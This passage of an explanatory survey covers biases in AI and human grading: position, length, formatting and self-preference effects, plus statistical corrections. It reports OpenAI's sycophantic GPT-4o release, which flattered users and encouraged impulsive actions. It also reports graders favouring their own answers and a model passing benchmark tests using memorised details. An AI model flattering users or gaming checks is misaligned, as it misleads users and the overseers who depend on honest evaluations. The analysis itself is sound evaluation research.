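F is therefore 160 more than S, and at least 160 pairs received contradictory verdicts. In each of those pairs, one of the two verdicts is wrong unless the answers are equally good, though we don't know which. Even when the answers are equally good, a regular preference for the first position is a bias.

There were at least 160 contradictions, but the total isn't enough to work out the exact number. All 1,000 pairs could be contradictory, with 580 favouring the first position and 420 the second. Even then, a grader with no position bias would produce a split that uneven less than once in a million tests.

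In *MEDit-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for video editing, Gemini-3.5-flash compared human edits with AI edits. It preferred the human edit 55.6% of the time when that edit came first and 20.2% when it came second. The average is 37.9%, so order moved the result 17.7 points either way. Showing the human edit first every time would have changed the winner. Repeating the test in the same order would not have exposed the problem, because the repeated verdicts were highly consistent.

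Averaging over both orders stops order from favouring either answer, but it can make a real preference look weaker. A grader that always picks the first answer gives every system a win rate of exactly 50%. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), Llama 3.1 70B chose its own product descriptions in 63% of all verdicts, but in 83% of the cases where it made the same choice in both orders.

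With numerical scores, the two effects can be separated for each pair. Let s(A,B) be how strongly a grader prefers the first answer when A comes first and B second. Then

content part = ½[s(A,B) − s(B,A)], order part = ½[s(A,B) + s(B,A)].

If a grader prefers A by three points when A comes first, and B by one point when B comes first, the content part is one point in A's favour and the order part is two points in favour of whichever reply comes first. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) describes a trained evaluator whose order part was on average 1.5 times as large as its content part. The content part alone still matched people's preferences 64.7% of the time.

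### Order bias in recent graders

Researchers had documented order bias in AI graders by 2023. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 graders on MT-Bench in March and April 2026, with built-in reasoning switched off. The first answer's share of wins differed from 50% by 0.4 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6, 3.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for the small model Qwen 3 8B. Qwen 3 8B was also the most repeatable grader, with test–retest reliability of 0.992.

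Some of these figures may reflect more than the order of the answers. Llama 3.3 70B had a reported lean of 5.7 points, which by the arithmetic above requires contradictory verdicts on at least 11.4% of pairs, but its verdicts changed with the order on only 7.7%. Ties could explain the gap. A grader that favours neither position but calls a tie 10% of the time picks the first answer in 45% of its verdicts, which looks like a five-point lean if the total includes ties.

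A grader that is nearly neutral on one task can be biased on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 leaned by only 4.1 points on MT-Bench but overwhelmingly favoured the second position on the summaries in *BayesJudge*. Claude Opus 4.6 showed one of the most visible order effects in *Tampered ML* (2026), where models chose between a research design and a copy with a planted flaw. When Opus chose correctly in only one order, its explanation for that choice identified the flaw 92% of the time, so it could recognise most of the flaws in the designs it chose in the other order.

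Other tests report only how often order changes verdicts. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a test on AI answers that contain advertising, the rate averaged 31.4% across eight graders. On one dataset in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-5.2 gave contradictory verdicts on 55.6% of pairs.

Many of these contradictions may do little harm to a ranking. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, had six models compare school texts that teachers had ranked by how easy they were to understand. GPT-5.4-mini made the same choice in both orders for 66% of the most closely matched pairs and 96% of the most unequal ones. Gemma-3-4B did so on only 22% of all pairs, yet its ranking correlated at 0.68 with the teachers'. GPT-5.4-nano was consistent on 78% of pairs, and its ranking correlated at 0.69. The close pairs cause most of the contradictions but have little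 influence on the final order.

### Opposite biases can cancel

Brocai and Becker's results also show how an average can hide order bias. When GPT-5.4-mini contradicted itself on the school texts, it favoured the first position 97% of the time, but on a set of student essays it did so only 3% of the time.

| Set | Contradictory pairs per 1,000 | First position favoured | Second position favoured | Lean |
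|---|---|---|---|---|
| School texts | 200 | 194 | 6 | 9.4 points to the first |
| Student essays | 270 | 8 | 262 | 12.7 points to the second |
| Equal mix of both | 235 | 101 | 134 | 1.6 points to the second |

An average score shift of zero shows only that any biases cancel out across the items and graders in the test, so someone who saw only the average could wrongly think the grading was neutral. With a different mix of tasks, the biases could stop cancelling out. Developers can check for this by reporting the score shift separately for each grader and type of item.

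### Changes to tone, length and formatting

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, studied twelve possible biases in six AI graders. For most of them, the researchers changed one answer or the instructions and counted how many verdicts stayed the same. Verdicts also vary between identical runs, so the researchers measured that variation as well. Subtracting it gives the additional share of verdicts that changed, in percentage points:

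| Change | GPT-4o | Claude-3.5 | Range across six graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the two answers | 15 | 8 | 4 to 34 |
| Make an answer longer without improving it | 2 | 5 | 2 to 11 |
| Rewrite an answer in an emotional tone | 30 | 34 | 19 to 34 |
| Add an invented citation | 14 | 5 | 1 to 24 |
| Say that most people prefer one answer | 13 | 31 | 13 to 31 |

These numbers count changed verdicts in either direction, so they measure sensitivity rather than bias. For tone, Ye and colleagues do report a direction. Emotional rewriting typically made graders less accurate when it altered the better answer and more accurate when it altered the worse one, so graders tended to mark emotional answers down. The effect of length differed between models. Some favored longer answers and others marked them down.

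Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, measured the direction of bias in five graders. Some pairs presented the same content once in plain prose and once with markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points. Others paired an answer with an expanded version about 2.8 times as long. The table shows the percentage of pairs on which each grader preferred the formatted or longer version, minus the percentage on which it preferred the other.

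| Grader | Formatted version | Longer version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +76 | +40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +72 | +24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +68 | −12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +40 | +44 |
| GPT-4o | +10 | −4 |

The length results come from only 50 pairs, so if Claude rarely declared ties, its apparent preference for short answers could be due to chance. Order bias in the same study was at most 4 points.

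Experiments like this can reveal effects that don't show up in a correlation. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.001) between the length of existing answers and Llama 3.3 70B's verdicts on them. But those answers also differed in many other ways, which could have hidden an effect of length. Soumik's pairs differed mainly in length.

### When the change also affects quality

Swapping two answers cannot make either of them better. A longer answer, however, may be clearer, and formatting may make an answer easier to read. The equation then gains a term:

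shift in average score = change in bias + change in true quality.

If longer versions score 0.5 points higher and really are 0.3 points better, only 0.2 points of the shift are bias. Researchers therefore have to argue that a change is irrelevant to quality.

Soumik had two human raters compare 30 of the pairs, each with a formatted and a plain version. They chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while four of the five AI graders chose it 73% to 97% of the time. With so few pairs, the smallest of these gaps could be due to chance, and the human raters could have biases of their own, but the larger gaps are hard to explain by formatting making the text easier to read.

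Another approach is to make the changed answer worse. *BabelJudge* (2026) lengthens answers by repeating sentences they already contain. This adds nothing useful, so a grader that prefers the padded version is making a mistake. The test can miss a weak preference for length, though, because the repetition may count against the answer more than the length counts in its favor. Preferring a longer answer is sometimes correct, such as when the shorter one has been cut off. Soumik also tested this case and found that all five graders chose the complete version at least 88% of the time.

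Rewriting can introduce accidental changes too. An AI model asked to make a blunt answer polite might also correct its spelling, so the score would reflect both changes. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by rewriting twice. The model makes the blunt answer polite, then makes the polite version blunt again. *RATE* compares the scores of these two rewritten versions, which should both have the corrected spelling.

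A change can leave an answer's wording intact but still give the grader relevant information. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes changes that add "GPT-4:" or "GPT-2:" before an answer, or a note that most reviewers had found it unhelpful. A grader that cannot check an answer might reasonably trust GPT-4 more than GPT-2. Whether this counts as bias depends on whether the grader is meant to predict which answer is right or to judge only what the answer contains.

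Xu and colleagues also changed scores without editing the text. They identified patterns in three models' internal activity that distinguished biased gradings from ordinary ones. Adding such a pattern while the model graded an unchanged answer reproduced the biased scores, and subtracting it during a biased grading restored the original ones. Random patterns of the same strength had about a tenth of the effect. This is good evidence that the patterns influence scores, but the researchers needed examples they had already classified as biased to identify the patterns.

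### Searching for biases nobody listed

All of these tests begin with someone suspecting a particular feature. *BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) tries to automate the search for new biases. The system starts with seven known biases and pairs of answers in which one is better. An AI "teacher" rewrites the worse answers to exploit the known biases, and the grader under test judges the pairs and explains its choices. When the grader chooses wrongly, the system asks it to explain further. The teacher reads these explanations, proposes new biases and merges duplicates.

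The system then checks each proposed bias on JudgeBench, a set of problems with objectively correct answers. The teacher rewrites every wrong answer to exploit the bias, and the system accepts the bias if the grader's error rate rises. It accepted between 14 and 48 biases for each of seven small open models. These included preferences for novel information and for answers that exactly match a source's wording. The rewritten answers raised the error rate by an average of 6.9 percentage points.

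The number of biases is less convincing evidence than the increase in errors. The system accepts any increase, so a useless rewrite would pass about half the time. If a fifth of the verdicts on about 620 pairs changed at random, the useless rewrites that passed would appear to raise the error rate by about 1.4 points on average. Chance could therefore have added many items to the list but is unlikely to explain the whole 6.9 points. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) corrects for the number of tests in a similar search for biases in hiring, loan and university admission decisions. It found unlisted biases involving, for example, Spanish fluency and formal writing.

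Lai and colleagues also checked whether the rewrites changed quality. In a sample, the share of supposedly wrong answers that matched the correct one rose from 6.6% to 8.5%, too small an increase to explain most of the extra errors.

Their check on length is less reassuring. On a different benchmark, rewriting answers raised two graders' error rates by about 21 points on average. Cutting the rewritten answers to roughly their original length left an increase of only 2.2 points. The researchers conclude that length was not the key cause, but cutting the extra text removed nearly 90% of the increase. Shortening an answer can also damage it and make it easier to reject, so the test doesn't show how much of the effect came from length.

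The system also produced JudgeBench-Pro, a benchmark on which GPT-4o was wrong 74.7% of the time. Lai and colleagues built it from rewritten pairs that another model, Qwen3-32B, had judged wrongly whichever answer came first. High error rates on such a set show that different models can share weaknesses, but are little help in estimating how often graders make these mistakes in ordinary use.

### Experiments on human raters

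Researchers can also randomise what human raters see. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), workers rated several AI responses to tasks from their jobs. One wave of the survey showed the responses in a fixed order and another in random order. The researchers estimated the effect of position from the random wave and used it to adjust the fixed-order ratings. The adjustment assumes that the remaining difference between the waves also came from the ordering, rather than from different workers taking part.

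*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), presented at the AI conference AAAI, examined how seeing an AI system's answer affects people trying to check it. The researchers gave 106 freelancers 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. For each question, participants first stated how confident they were in each choice. They then saw GPT-4's answer, which they knew was usually but not always right, and revised their confidence. Finally, they researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a last estimate.

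Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing the research, even when it was wrong. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. Half of the participants, chosen at random, received a list of questions from GPT-4 to guide their research. The list did not improve accuracy, which was 73% with it and 74% without it. Accepting every GPT-4 answer would have scored 75%.

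The aggregate figures alone imply a bias. GPT-4's accuracy was 75% throughout, so if participants' average confidence in its answers rose during the research, they had too little confidence beforehand or too much afterwards. The increase on wrong answers points more directly to confirmation bias, because good evidence should usually reduce confidence in a wrong answer. But GPT-4 answered only 12 questions wrong, and the online evidence on those questions may also have been misleading.

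The experiment did not randomise whether participants saw GPT-4's answer before their research, so it cannot isolate the effect of seeing the answer. A future study could show the answer to half of the raters before their research and to the other half afterwards. Both groups would end with the same information, so any average difference in final confidence would be bias.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who could talk to an AI model answered questions better than people or the model alone. On general-knowledge questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that ended in a right answer and 5.6 in those that ended in a wrong one. Accuracy was highest when people sent no messages. The reanalysis suggests that people may simply have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest.

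Suppose someone knows the answers to 40% of a set of four-choice questions, and the model is right 70% of the time whether or not the person knows the answer. Alone, the person would score 55% by guessing the rest. Accepting the model's answers to the rest would instead raise the score to 40% + 60% × 70% = 82%, even if the person caught none of its mistakes on those questions. The message counts don't prove that people did this, because harder questions could also lead to longer conversations. The reanalysis found no such pattern on questions about long stories, which people had no time to read in full.

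### What bias-bounded scores guarantee

Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, adjust an AI grader's scores so that irrelevant changes rarely move them far. Let D be a batch of outputs, and let D′ be the same batch after a random change of a chosen type, such as rewording. The adjusted scores M are "bias-bounded" if

Pr[‖M(D) − M(D′)‖ > τ] ≤ δ,

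where ‖·‖ is the distance between two lists of scores. With τ = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, for example, a random change moves the list by more than 0.5 at most 1% of the time.

The method first samples changes and measures Δ, the root-mean-square distance that they move the original scores. The standard version then requires

τ > Δ√(2/δ).

For the values above, Δ must be below about 0.035. If it is larger, the evaluator can shrink all the scores towards a central value, which reduces Δ in proportion. The last step adds random noise.

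Shrinking the scores makes the guarantee easier to meet without making the grader fairer. Suppose formatting raises an answer's score by one point, while being the better answer raises it by two. If the evaluator shrinks the spread of scores to a tenth, these effects become 0.1 and 0.2 points. Formatting still matters half as much as quality, and the ranking before noise is added stays the same. The noise does not enforce the guarantee either, because the theorem sets a maximum amount of noise but no minimum. A grader that gave every output the same score would satisfy the definition perfectly.

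In tests with four graders, the adjusted scores kept a correlation of 61% to 99% with the original rankings. High correlations are unsurprising when shrinking preserves the order, and they don't show that the adjusted scores are more accurate.

The guarantee covers only the batch and types of change that the evaluator tested. It extends to unknown biases only if their effects are no larger than those measured, which can't be confirmed for a bias that hasn't been found. The guarantee can also fail if the sample of changes makes the grader look less sensitive than it is. Feuer and colleagues do not claim that the scores are accurate. A grader could add a point to every answer, changed or not, without being any more sensitive to the changes.

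## Patterns in votes and scores from systems in use

Most grading records come from ordinary use, not from experiments that change an answer's length or position to measure the effect. Website visitors vote for the answer they prefer, AI models grade their own answers alongside those of other models, and software tests pass or fail code. Analysts can compare the verdicts on long and short answers, but those answers usually differ in other ways too.

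### Adjusting a leaderboard for style

Arena (2026), the voting site formerly called Chatbot Arena, had collected 6,820,793 votes on 366 text models by 10 June 2026. With this many votes, random error is small. One model with 61,974 votes had a rating margin of ±3 points, which changes its chance of beating an equal opponent by less than half a percentage point. Bias, such as a shared preference among voters for long answers, is a greater concern.

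The site turns votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, in which each AI system has a strength β and the difference in strength sets the odds of winning. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added terms for style:

log(chance A wins / chance B wins) = β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …

Each z is a difference in style between the two answers, and each γ measures how strongly that difference is associated with votes. For length, z is the difference in length divided by the combined length, so 20 extra words change z more when the answers are short. The other features are the numbers of headings, bold phrases and lists. The adjusted leaderboard ranks systems by β alone, which predicts the system that would win if both answers had the same style.

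Suppose systems A and B meet 1,000 times, and let z be 1 when A's answer is longer and −1 when B's is.

| | Pairs | A wins | A's win rate | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's answer is longer | 800 | 480 | 60% | 0.405 |
| B's answer is longer | 200 | 60 | 30% | −0.847 |
| All pairs | 1,000 | 540 | 54% | |

The two log-odds equal (β_A − β_B) + γ and (β_A − β_B) − γ. Solving for both unknowns gives a strength difference (β_A − β_B) of −0.221 and a length coefficient (γ) of 0.626. At equal length, A would win 44.5% of the time, so B moves into first place. Either result is unlikely to be due to chance, since the 95% interval for A's win rate is 51% to 57% before the adjustment and 40% to 49% after it.

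Of the style features, length had by far the largest effect on the real votes. After adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Opus and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place. Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, later extended the method to emoji and emotional tone.

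The site also tries to remove careless votes. In September 2025 it began excluding users with statistically anomalous voting patterns, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. This should reduce random error, but it should not remove a preference that most voters share, because such a preference is not anomalous.

### Votes for answers with citations

Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, applied the same kind of regression to 12,652 votes on AI systems that search the web. The coefficients were 0.334 for length and 0.209 for the number of citations. A one-unit difference on the normalised scales would therefore raise an even chance of winning to 58% for length and 55% for citations.

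An AI model then checked whether the cited pages supported the claims in about 800 conversations. Citations that supported a claim had a coefficient of 0.29, and irrelevant ones had almost the same coefficient, 0.27. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

The association between irrelevant citations and votes is better evidence of bias than the coefficient on length, because an irrelevant citation doesn't support the claim. It isn't conclusive, because answers with more irrelevant citations may also contain more claims, and voters may have liked the extra content. Some of the sources counted as irrelevant were also loosely related to the claim. Miroyan and colleagues describe the analysis as correlational and treat votes as personal preferences rather than judgements of correctness.

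The length coefficient was less than half as large, at 0.156, when users wanted to look up a fact. A general preference for long text would not obviously depend on the question, so users may prefer longer answers partly because those answers are more useful.

### When longer answers really are better

The main objection to style adjustment is that length can reflect quality as well as bias. Li and colleagues give the example of a reasoning question, where explaining each step makes an answer both longer and better. The length coefficient then combines the effects of quality and bias, which can't be separated using the votes alone. In the example with 1,000 pairs, voters' preference for length raised A's win rate by 9.5 points if the whole effect is bias. If the whole effect is quality, A deserved its 54% win rate, and the adjustment introduced a 9.5-point bias against it. A is the better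 system if more than about 58% of the length effect comes from quality.

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) provide some support for the objection in *Play Favorites*. Nine AI models graded 5,364 answers that trained human raters had also scored. The AI graders gave longer answers higher scores, but this association nearly disappeared once the regression included the human scores. The AI graders therefore did not reward length more than people did. Either the longer answers were better, or the human raters shared the bias.

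Other evidence suggests that answers can win votes through style without being better in substance. *Style Outweighs Substance* found no correlation between AI graders' preferences and more concrete measures of how well models behave.

The direction of a length bias is easier to establish than the correct ranking. If a controlled experiment shows that similar graders reward useless padding, part of the length coefficient is bias, and that bias favours whichever system writes longer answers. To judge whether that system deserves its rank, we also need to know how large the biased part is. But if a system leads both before and after adjusting for length, its lead holds however the length effect divides into bias and real quality, as long as neither part is negative.

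### Does a model favour its own answers?

A model that usually prefers its own answers may be biased, or its answers may be the best. Analysts can separate the two by keeping the answer fixed and changing the grader. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 clinical questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without knowing who wrote them. The researchers calculated

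self-preference = average rank from the other models − rank from the answer's own model.

A rank of 1 is best, so a positive result means that the model placed its answer higher than the others did. The average was 1.22 places, and all eight models had positive results. The published averages imply the following ranks for four of them:

| Model | Rank from the other models | Rank from itself | Self-preference | Rate at which it ranked its own answer above a rival's |
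|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.7 | 1.7 | +2.9 | 89.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | +1.0 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.6 | 5.9 | +0.7 | 30.2% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 7.0 | 6.7 | +0.3 | 18.8% |

The other models also put Opus's answers near the top, so Opus could raise them by only about one place, even though the last column makes Opus look the most biased and the Qwen models look modest.

The measured difference can overstate how far a model raises its own answer, because the other seven models push that answer down when they move their own up. If all eight were equally biased, a measured difference of 1.22 places would mean that each raised its own answer by about 1.07. A careless grader also tends to put every answer nearer the middle of the list, which raises its own answer if that answer is weak. This could explain the small Qwen results, but not the result for GPT-5.6 Sol, which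 moved its answers well past the middle.

Showing the models who wrote each answer slightly reduced the average effect, from 1.24 to 1.15 places on the same questions, so the models seem to favour something in the text rather than the name. That could be a style, a good point that the other models miss, or a mistake that the model makes itself. The doctors' review of the answers was incomplete, so the study can't show which rankings were more accurate.

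The wrong comparison can also hide a bias. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four families of open models judge pairs of answers from those families. On average, Yi models gave Yi answers 49.7% of the support in each comparison and gave other families' answers 50.1%, which looks neutral. But Yi's answers were the weakest, and graders from the other families gave them only 42.1%. Yi graders therefore gave Yi answers 7.6 percentage points more support than other graders gave the same answers. Across the four families, this gap ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points.

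To check their result against human verdicts, Awuni and colleagues added these verdicts to a regression on a subset of the pairs. The same-family coefficient barely changed, at 0.382 with the verdicts and 0.370 without them. This check is fairly weak, because the two human raters agreed on only 266 of 400 pairs. Familiar wording may explain much of the preference. Text from a grader's own family was about twice as predictable to it per word, and accounting for this reduced the same-family coefficient by 61%.

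### Tests with an outside reference

Human scores can help distinguish self-preference from other differences between graders. Spiliopoulou and colleagues fitted a regression of this form:

AI score = leniency + b × human score + self-preference + family preference.

Each grader has its own leniency, and b measures how closely its scores follow human scores. The self-preference term applies only when a model grades its own answer, and the family term applies only when it grades a related model's answer. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers higher than the human scores predicted, while Llama 3 8B scored its own lower. The effects were small, but about as large as the 0.02-point difference between the scores of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

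The method assumes that human and AI graders share any other biases. If an AI grader favors long answers more than people do and also writes long answers, the regression will count some of its length bias as self-preference.

Questions with objectively right answers allow a stricter test of whether a grader favours its own answers. A model that gets a question wrong may choose its own answer over a correct one simply because it can't solve the problem. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore replaced the grader's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. A grader that favours itself should choose its own wrong answers over correct ones more often than it chooses other models' wrong answers.

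On the MMLU exam questions, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 35.5% and other models' wrong answers 35.2%, so its apparent self-preference was just poor grading. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers 62.0% and other models' 42.7%, a difference of 19.3 points, but this is based on only 50 questions. Across 37,448 comparisons, including some from tasks where other AI models supplied the reference verdicts, poor grading accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured.

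In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) measure self-preference without right answers or human labels by comparing answers of similar quality. Two outside AI models scored each answer from 0 to 10, and the researchers kept pairs whose average scores differed by at most 0.25. They then measured how often each model chose its own answer and subtracted a baseline taken from comparisons that did not involve its answers. Among the 20 models tested, more capable models did not generally show less self-preference, and sometimes showed more.

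This test depends on the two outside models. If they overrate a certain style, an answer with that style may be worse than the one it is paired with. On a sample of deliberately difficult cases, three experts who grouped answers by quality agreed with 79.8% of the researchers' classifications of pairs as equal or unequal.

Self-preference does not always affect rankings. Across 7,489 verdicts in *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, graders were slightly more lenient towards models from their own family, but accounting for this made little difference to how the models compared.

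### When user approval pointed the wrong way

In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), one change in the update was a new training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. This type of training makes highly rated responses more likely, so if users approve of agreeable answers slightly too often, the model can develop a much stronger bias towards agreeing.

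Before the release, OpenAI gave the model to a small group of users and tracked their ratings, choices between answers and how they used it. The users seemed to like it, and the company's standard evaluations also looked good. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the positive user results. It completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear. The company changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

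The user test could show which version people preferred but not why, because greater usefulness and greater flattery would both raise approval. The test also relied partly on the same kind of feedback as the training, so a model that had learned to earn approval should get more of it even if its answers were no more useful. None of the evaluations that OpenAI required before release tested for sycophancy.

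The approval figures were misleading, and only other information showed in which direction. The expert testers had noticed a change in tone, and OpenAI's written rules for its models already discouraged flattery. Users who enjoy flattery are not necessarily mistaken, but their approval is a biased measure of how helpful or safe a model is.

OpenAI's account doesn't establish how much of the problem came from the ratings. It includes no vote totals, and it says the flattery may have come from a combination of several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

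### Tests that reject good code and accept bad code

Automatic tests can be systematically biased even though flattery doesn't affect them. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes in more detail the audit that found tests rejecting correct solutions. The audit covered 138 problems that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required a particular implementation. In another 18.8%, they checked for features that the task description did not mention. One test required a function named "get_annotation", a name the task never gave, so a correct solution that used another name would fail.

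These flaws lower some models' scores more than others', because a model that saw the solutions in training can pass an unfair test that an equally skilled model that hadn't seen them would fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its reasoning included details from the software's release notes about a setting that the tests required but the task didn't mention.

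OpenAI selected problems that a model often failed, so its audit was much better suited to finding undeserved failures than undeserved passes. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, looked mainly at passes. It asked four maintainers of software projects in the benchmark to review 296 AI-written changes and decide whether they would accept each one into the project, without telling them whether a person or an AI had written it.

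The maintainers also reviewed human-written changes that the projects had previously accepted, and approved only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% became 50%. Even after this correction, acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below the test scores, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. The correction assumes that the maintainers' extra strictness affected human and AI work equally. The newest model in the study was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, so the gap may differ for current models.

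The direction of the overall bias depends on whether undeserved passes outnumber undeserved failures. Suppose a model passes 80% of the problems, which is close to the best score when OpenAI published its audit. Even if 60% of its failures were undeserved, they would lower its score by only 12 points. The tests would still be too lenient overall if more than 15% of its passes were undeserved. In METR's study, maintainers rejected a far higher share of passing changes than that. Maintainers also reviewed failed solutions to 27 problems for METR and found that the tests had rejected valid work on only one.

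However, the maintainers applied broader standards than the tests did, and rejected some working code because it was badly written or did not follow the project's conventions. METR's results show that the tests were too lenient if the benchmark score is meant to predict whether a project would accept the code. If the score is meant to measure only whether the code works, the direction of the bias is less certain, because the changes rejected for those reasons deserved to pass.

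## Correcting for bias with a small checked sample

An evaluator who can get even a few hundred reference labels can measure a grader's bias directly. Statistics based on votes alone can't isolate that bias, because they also reflect the items being graded. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) analysed Claude Haiku 4.5's marks for 180 short science answers, each with a ten-point checklist. A standard reliability coefficient was almost the same for Haiku's verdicts (0.522) as for error-free ones (0.523), so it didn't reveal the bias. Comparing the verdicts with the correct ones showed that Haiku accepted 10.4% of the points that an answer lacked and rejected only 0.1% of those it contained, so it gave the average answer about half a point too much.

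A checked sample lets us estimate how many of the unchecked grades are wrong and in which direction, but not which ones. Suppose a grader passes 7,000 of 10,000 outputs, and experts check a random 400. The experts pass 12 outputs that the grader failed and fail 46 that it passed. The grader's pass rate in the sample is therefore 34/400, or 8.5 percentage points, too high. In the full set, we should expect about 1,150 undeserved passes and 300 undeserved fails.

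### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Epidemiologists have long had the same problem with imperfect medical tests. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), by Rogan and Gladen, warns that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of how many have the disease, and gives a correction. In the notation used earlier, T is the share of outputs that deserve to pass, and α and β are the grader's false-pass and false-fail rates, so its pass rate is

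P = T(1 − β) + (1 − T)α.

Solving for T gives

T = (P − α) / (1 − α − β).

In the sample above, the experts judged 246 outputs good, and the grader failed 12 of those, or about 5%. It passed 46 of the other 154, or about 30%. In other words, it judged 95% of good outputs and 70% of bad ones correctly. With a pass rate of 0.70, the correction gives

T = (0.70 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30 − 0.05) = 0.40 / 0.65 ≈ 0.615.

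The same grader can be too lenient with one system and too strict with another, even if its error rates never change:

| Outputs that deserve to pass | Outputs the grader passes | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 56% | +16 points |
| 61.5% | 70% | +8.5 points |
| 86% | 86% | 0 |
| 95% | 92% | −3 points |

The grader mistakenly passes more outputs from a weak system, which produces more bad ones, and mistakenly fails more from a strong system, which produces more good ones. The two kinds of error balance when T = α/(α + β), which is 86% here. As a result, the grader understates every difference between systems by 35%.

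The correction also magnifies sampling error, because it divides by 0.65. If a grader passed good and bad outputs at the same rate, the denominator would be zero, and its pass rate would contain no information about T.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, tested the correction on human votes from Chatbot Arena. They used 10% of the votes to estimate GPT-4.1-mini's error rates, then corrected its verdicts on the rest. This removed most of the bias in the win rates of all six models. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate at least 95% of the time but were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

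### Prediction-powered inference

A more general method works for scores as well as pass-or-fail verdicts, and doesn't involve error rates. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it to combine a small labelled dataset with predictions from a machine-learning system, without assuming anything about that system. For grading, the formula is

estimate = average verdict on unchecked items + average of (label − verdict) on checked items.

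The average verdict has an expected value of T plus the grader's bias. If the checked items are a random sample, the average correction has an expected value of minus the bias, so the sum of the two averages has an expected value of T. With a pass scored as 1 and a fail as 0, the example gives 0.70 + (12 − 46)/400 = 0.615.

In that sample, the experts also passed 61.5% of the outputs, so the grader's verdicts didn't change the estimate. They help when the sample is unrepresentative by chance. Suppose the experts pass 65% of another random sample, and the grader passes 72% of it. Because the grader passes only 70% of outputs overall, this sample probably contains too many good ones. The method therefore lowers the estimate from 65% to 63%.

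If the grader is poor, this adjustment can add more noise than it removes. *PPI++* (2023) solves the problem by giving the grader's verdicts a weight λ:

estimate = average label + λ × (average verdict on unchecked items − average verdict on checked items).

At λ = 0, the evaluator ignores the grader, and at λ = 1, this is the original method. The estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ, as *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains, so the evaluator can choose the weight that gives the most precise result. With the error rates above, 400 random labels and an unlimited supply of grades, the standard errors would be:

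| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Expert labels alone | 2.4 points |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 2.6 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | 1.9 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, best weight (λ = 0.73) | 1.8 points |

Here the Rogan–Gladen correction gives a less precise estimate than the expert labels alone, because it uses those labels only to estimate the grader's error rates and ignores the share of the random sample that the experts passed. Lee and colleagues found the same problem on Chatbot Arena, where none of the seven AI graders they tested would have given a more precise result than the human labels alone. Their formula implies that a grader equally accurate on good and bad outputs must be right at least 85% of the time to have any chance of helping. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough to help on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

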